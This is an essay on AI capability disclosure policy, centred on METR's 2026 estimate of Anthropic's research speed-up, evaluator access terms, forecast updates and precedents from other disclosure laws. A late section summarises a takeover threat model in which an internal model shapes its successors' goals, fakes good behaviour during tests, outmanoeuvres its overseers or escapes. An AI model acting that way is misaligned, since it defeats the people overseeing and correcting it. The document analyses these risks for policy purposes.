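In late 2026, inside information about Anthropic quickly changed what some outsiders believed, though no law required the company to share it. Anthropic let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and on 5 November METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Most of the METR staff involved supported that figure, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

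Five days later, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had previously given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

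METR's estimate was the biggest reason for the change. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The authors then extended several recent trends to estimate when each would lead to a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
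| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each extra point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match the current speed-up | February 2027 |

These methods share some of their evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. The February date also moves later if the model is required to match a smaller speed-up in May. But one of the trends comes from a graph that Anthropic chose to publish, and METR's estimate relied on data about unreleased models. Someone who knew only about the public models would have had less reason to change a forecast so much.

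Much of the information was not new, though. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier, and that company insiders had long warned that time was short. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Many readers had apparently discounted Anthropic's account of itself but believed METR, although they could not fully check either. METR's figure was also higher, so its independence can't explain the whole reaction. Still, a law that only requires companies to describe their own progress would probably achieve less than one that also lets outsiders check their claims.

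METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it didn't show readers how close the estimate was to twofold.

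The same issue came up in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, 16 weeks later, which is about how long frontier capability takes to double at the recent pace. Independent checking made the information more credible, but it took as long as the release lag for many models.

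News of METR's findings then spread quickly, and Scripps News ran an Associated Press story about them the same day (*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). But most of the people known to have changed their minds work on AI or write about it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a prominent reaction from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who warned that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

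People who accepted METR's estimate still disagreed about what it meant. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) came to expect that AI would automate AI research much sooner, but became only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow it later.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then grew less comfortable with that position. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Mastering other fields may require data that takes a long time to collect, and METR's report has no evidence about that. An official who wanted to wait could cite either essay as a reason.

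The case offers the least support for the last step, in which an institution acts. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. But a subpoena would only give Congress more information, which its members would still have to believe and act on. METR published two days after the congressional elections, so voters will not choose another Congress until 2028.

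### The terms on which evaluators get access

METR can investigate unreleased models only if companies agree, and it has had to make concessions. In its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR let any company withdraw until that company had approved the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked how the assessment was going could have left without the public ever knowing it had taken part. Companies could also remove or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned such changes only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

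The companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and these terms are no reason to doubt them. But the terms made the report less likely to include details that embarrass a company, which are often the ones that attract attention.

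In the later investigation of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had removed anything important. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like" and says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. After Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

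Under one such arrangement, METR (2026) found in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Most people could not have judged the survey themselves.

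A law could stop companies from quietly dropping these assessments by making them compulsory. It could also let a regulator decide which details are too sensitive to publish, since companies tend to remove too much.

### Reports to officials, experts and the public

The best audience for a report depends on which step is most likely to fail.

| Audience | What it can do | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
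| Officials only | Investigate, restrict a release or, with new powers, stop training | They don't act, because voters are not asking them to |
| Outside experts | Check the company's reasoning and warn others | Few people notice their warnings |
| General public | Vote, protest and put pressure on companies | People don't believe the report or lose interest |

Confidential reports need the fewest steps, because officials can act without public attention. In the earlier example, early action by insiders raised the chance of a brake within a year by about 6 percentage points, twice the gain from public disclosure that works a third of the time. But that example assumes officials want to slow development. When officials had early information about GPT-5.6, they limited its release but left OpenAI free to keep using it.

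*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts. Outside experts would then be better placed to find mistakes. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' current statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Published evidence would also help rival companies copy each other's safety methods, since they find it legally and socially difficult to share the details in private.

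Cotra also expects outside scientists to weigh speed against safety differently from company staff, since a catastrophe would harm them too but they would benefit much less than staff from faster progress. If these scientists help write industry-wide standards, the standards might slow development even without a public backlash. If readers can see an evaluator's evidence, a company gains less by choosing a friendly evaluator. However, when METR published its findings on Anthropic six weeks after Cotra's essay, most of the key evidence was missing.

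Public disclosure can also reassure people, and it brings a slowdown forward only if the truth is more alarming than what they already believe. Naam challenged forecasts of imminent superintelligence using data from OpenAI and Google themselves. The tasks AI could complete reliably inside these companies were less than a hundredth as long as *AI 2027* had projected. If Naam is right, people who read the data should become less worried, and a disclosure rule that had this effect would be working properly.

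### What disclosure laws have done in other fields

Governments have long required companies to publish information about pollution, safety and hygiene. In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that these rules work when people use the information in their ordinary decisions. Customers then choose differently, and the company notices and changes what it does. Their examples include the hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants have had to display since 1998, which diners see at the door as they decide whether to eat there.

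Even that example is disputed. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho and two colleagues found that the result did not hold up with better data. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness later also fell in neighbouring counties, which had not changed their grading.

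The closest precedent for disclosing AI capability is probably the US Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report how much of certain chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures. James Hamilton found that listed companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. Reported releases fell by nearly half over the next decade.

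Part of that reported decline may not have happened. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi later compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match. Lori Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could be due to factories that had dropped below the reporting threshold. AI disclosure laws also rely on thresholds and self-reporting, so they could produce similarly misleading figures.

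The inventory put pressure on companies through investors and bad publicity, without limiting how much they could pollute. In AI, investors might push the other way, because they would probably regard a powerful unreleased model as good news. A company that disclosed one might find it easier to raise money for the next. Reports of accidents are more like reports of pollution, because they suggest lawsuits and poor management. Requiring companies to disclose accidents is therefore more likely to make investors restrain them than requiring them to disclose capabilities.

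Disclosure may also make a law seem less necessary. If AI companies improved their safety practices to avoid embarrassment, as some chemical companies apparently did by cutting pollution, politicians would have less reason to impose a slowdown. Delaney and Acharya hoped for something like this when they recommended openness as a way to avoid harsh regulation. This could be a good outcome, but it would count against the fifth premise.

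Where the information appears also matters. Since 2010, US companies that own mines have had to include safety violations in their financial reports, even though the government already published them elsewhere. Hans Christensen and colleagues found in 2017 that injuries at these mines fell by 13% compared with mines whose owners did not file such reports. By analogy, one sentence in an AI company's financial report about how far its internal models are ahead of its released ones might have more effect than the same fact in a 200-page system card.

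Voters might also ignore quarterly reports on AI. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails because people face far too many disclosures and have little time or expertise for any of them.

### Whether openness makes rivals race harder

Anthropic said it removed evidence from METR's report because the information could help other developers move faster. Kokotajlo once had a similar worry about openness, but he explained why he had changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025).

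Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that delay because they would fear a backlash, faster competitors and a forced shutdown. This indirectly supports the fifth premise, since people who expect publicity to slow them down have a reason to avoid it.

Under such secrecy, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they would probably trust a system that was secretly pursuing the wrong goals. If the system turned out to be safe, the same small group would have enormous power.

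Kokotajlo also explains why telling only the government might backfire. A President who learned about a secret project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who had already approved the secrecy would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, because each of them could leak. Confidential reports could therefore give a company a powerful ally in keeping the public uninformed.

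The main objection is that announcing a milestone makes rivals race harder. Kokotajlo replies that they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will probably find out what is happening even if the American public does not. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Foreign governments are more likely than American competitors to know about a company's hidden capabilities already, because American companies probably don't spy on each other nearly as well. Even a company that is already racing as hard as it can will go faster if it learns which research direction works. Disclosure would help rivals more if it described the training method than if it gave only test scores, which show that something is possible but not how to do it. Competitors and investors often have a rough idea of a company's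 progress already, while voters may dismiss rumours as hype until a credible source confirms them. Publishing scores without methods would therefore inform the public more than it helped rivals.

Kokotajlo's own proposals go further. Once a company's models reached certain scores, it would publish its best internal results on every important measure and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it was still using internally. It would also publish its safety case and let employees criticise it without asking permission. Researchers could test the models themselves, which would remove much of the doubt about the company's claims. Kokotajlo accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, but expects company leaders and officials to exaggerate this risk.

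*AI 2040* proposes a more radical version as part of a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development by agreement. Nearly all frontier research would be public, including code, algorithms and experiments. The models' weights and some of the training data would stay inside special research data centres. Outgoing data would be limited to about one megabyte a second, to make models hard to steal, and would go into a free public database. The public could buy computing time in these centres and run experiments on the newest systems.

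The plan compares full openness with two more secretive options. Auditors inside the data centres could publish partly redacted reports, or researchers and auditors could work on site without being able to leave or send information out. According to a very rough estimate in the plan, 67% of algorithmic advances would leak under full openness, 47% under redacted reports and 14% if the researchers could not leave. The planners still prefer full openness because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. They also think companies would have less reason to race for algorithms that everyone would immediately share.

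*AI 2040* acknowledges that, under its plan, companies might avoid safety research that could make them look bad. It also expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan. More importantly for the timing of a slowdown, the plan pairs openness with an agreement to slow down, and openness helps each country check that the other is keeping to that agreement. This is a good argument that openness would help a slowdown last, but it has little bearing on whether openness would start one.

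### Rules that could widen the gap

Some disclosure rules might even delay a backlash. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from the AI Futures Project, argues against delaying the release of AI models unless companies also slow development and internal use.

The post's main concern is an AI takeover. Once a company lets an internal model automate its research, that model can shape the goals of its successors. A safety check before public release comes too late to prevent this. A system capable of taking over may also be able to fake good behaviour during tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape. Delaying only the release leaves this danger in place and gives the public less time to understand the technology and react.

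The post lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the rules that have delayed or could delay releases, because they require companies to assess or report on a model first. SB 53 probably causes only a short delay, since a normal system card can satisfy it. But a company that expects an embarrassing report can put it off by keeping the model internal. This would lengthen the release lag, and the public would find out later than without the rule.

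The post concedes that early release has downsides, such as making it easier for people to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Delaying the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably make people safer in the short term. The longer-term effect is less clear, because public access also helps defenders, and gradual releases let people learn about the risks before the models become much stronger.

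The other main drawback is that competitors can use a public model in their own research or train their models on its answers. This speeds up the field and reduces the leader's advantage, and the post calls it plausibly the biggest drawback. Safeguards that block frontier AI research, like those on Claude Fable 5, might reduce this problem.

The earlier threshold model gives a rough idea of how large this second drawback would have to be to outweigh the benefit of immediate release. In that model, the frontier reaches 3.2θ before the slowdown takes effect if models are released immediately, and 6.9θ if they are released after a four-month lag. Immediate release would lose this advantage only if it sped up research enough to cut the doubling time to about 2.2 months. That is a large change, particularly since the leading company can use its best model for research whether or not it releases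 it.

The post also accepts that delaying releases could be a first step towards slowing internal use, and says people who support delays for that reason should admit it. A footnote suggests that companies release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that purpose, which is close to the rules Brinton and Patel propose. A disclosure rule can avoid the problem more simply if the duty to report begins with internal use, because a company then can't delay the report by delaying the release.
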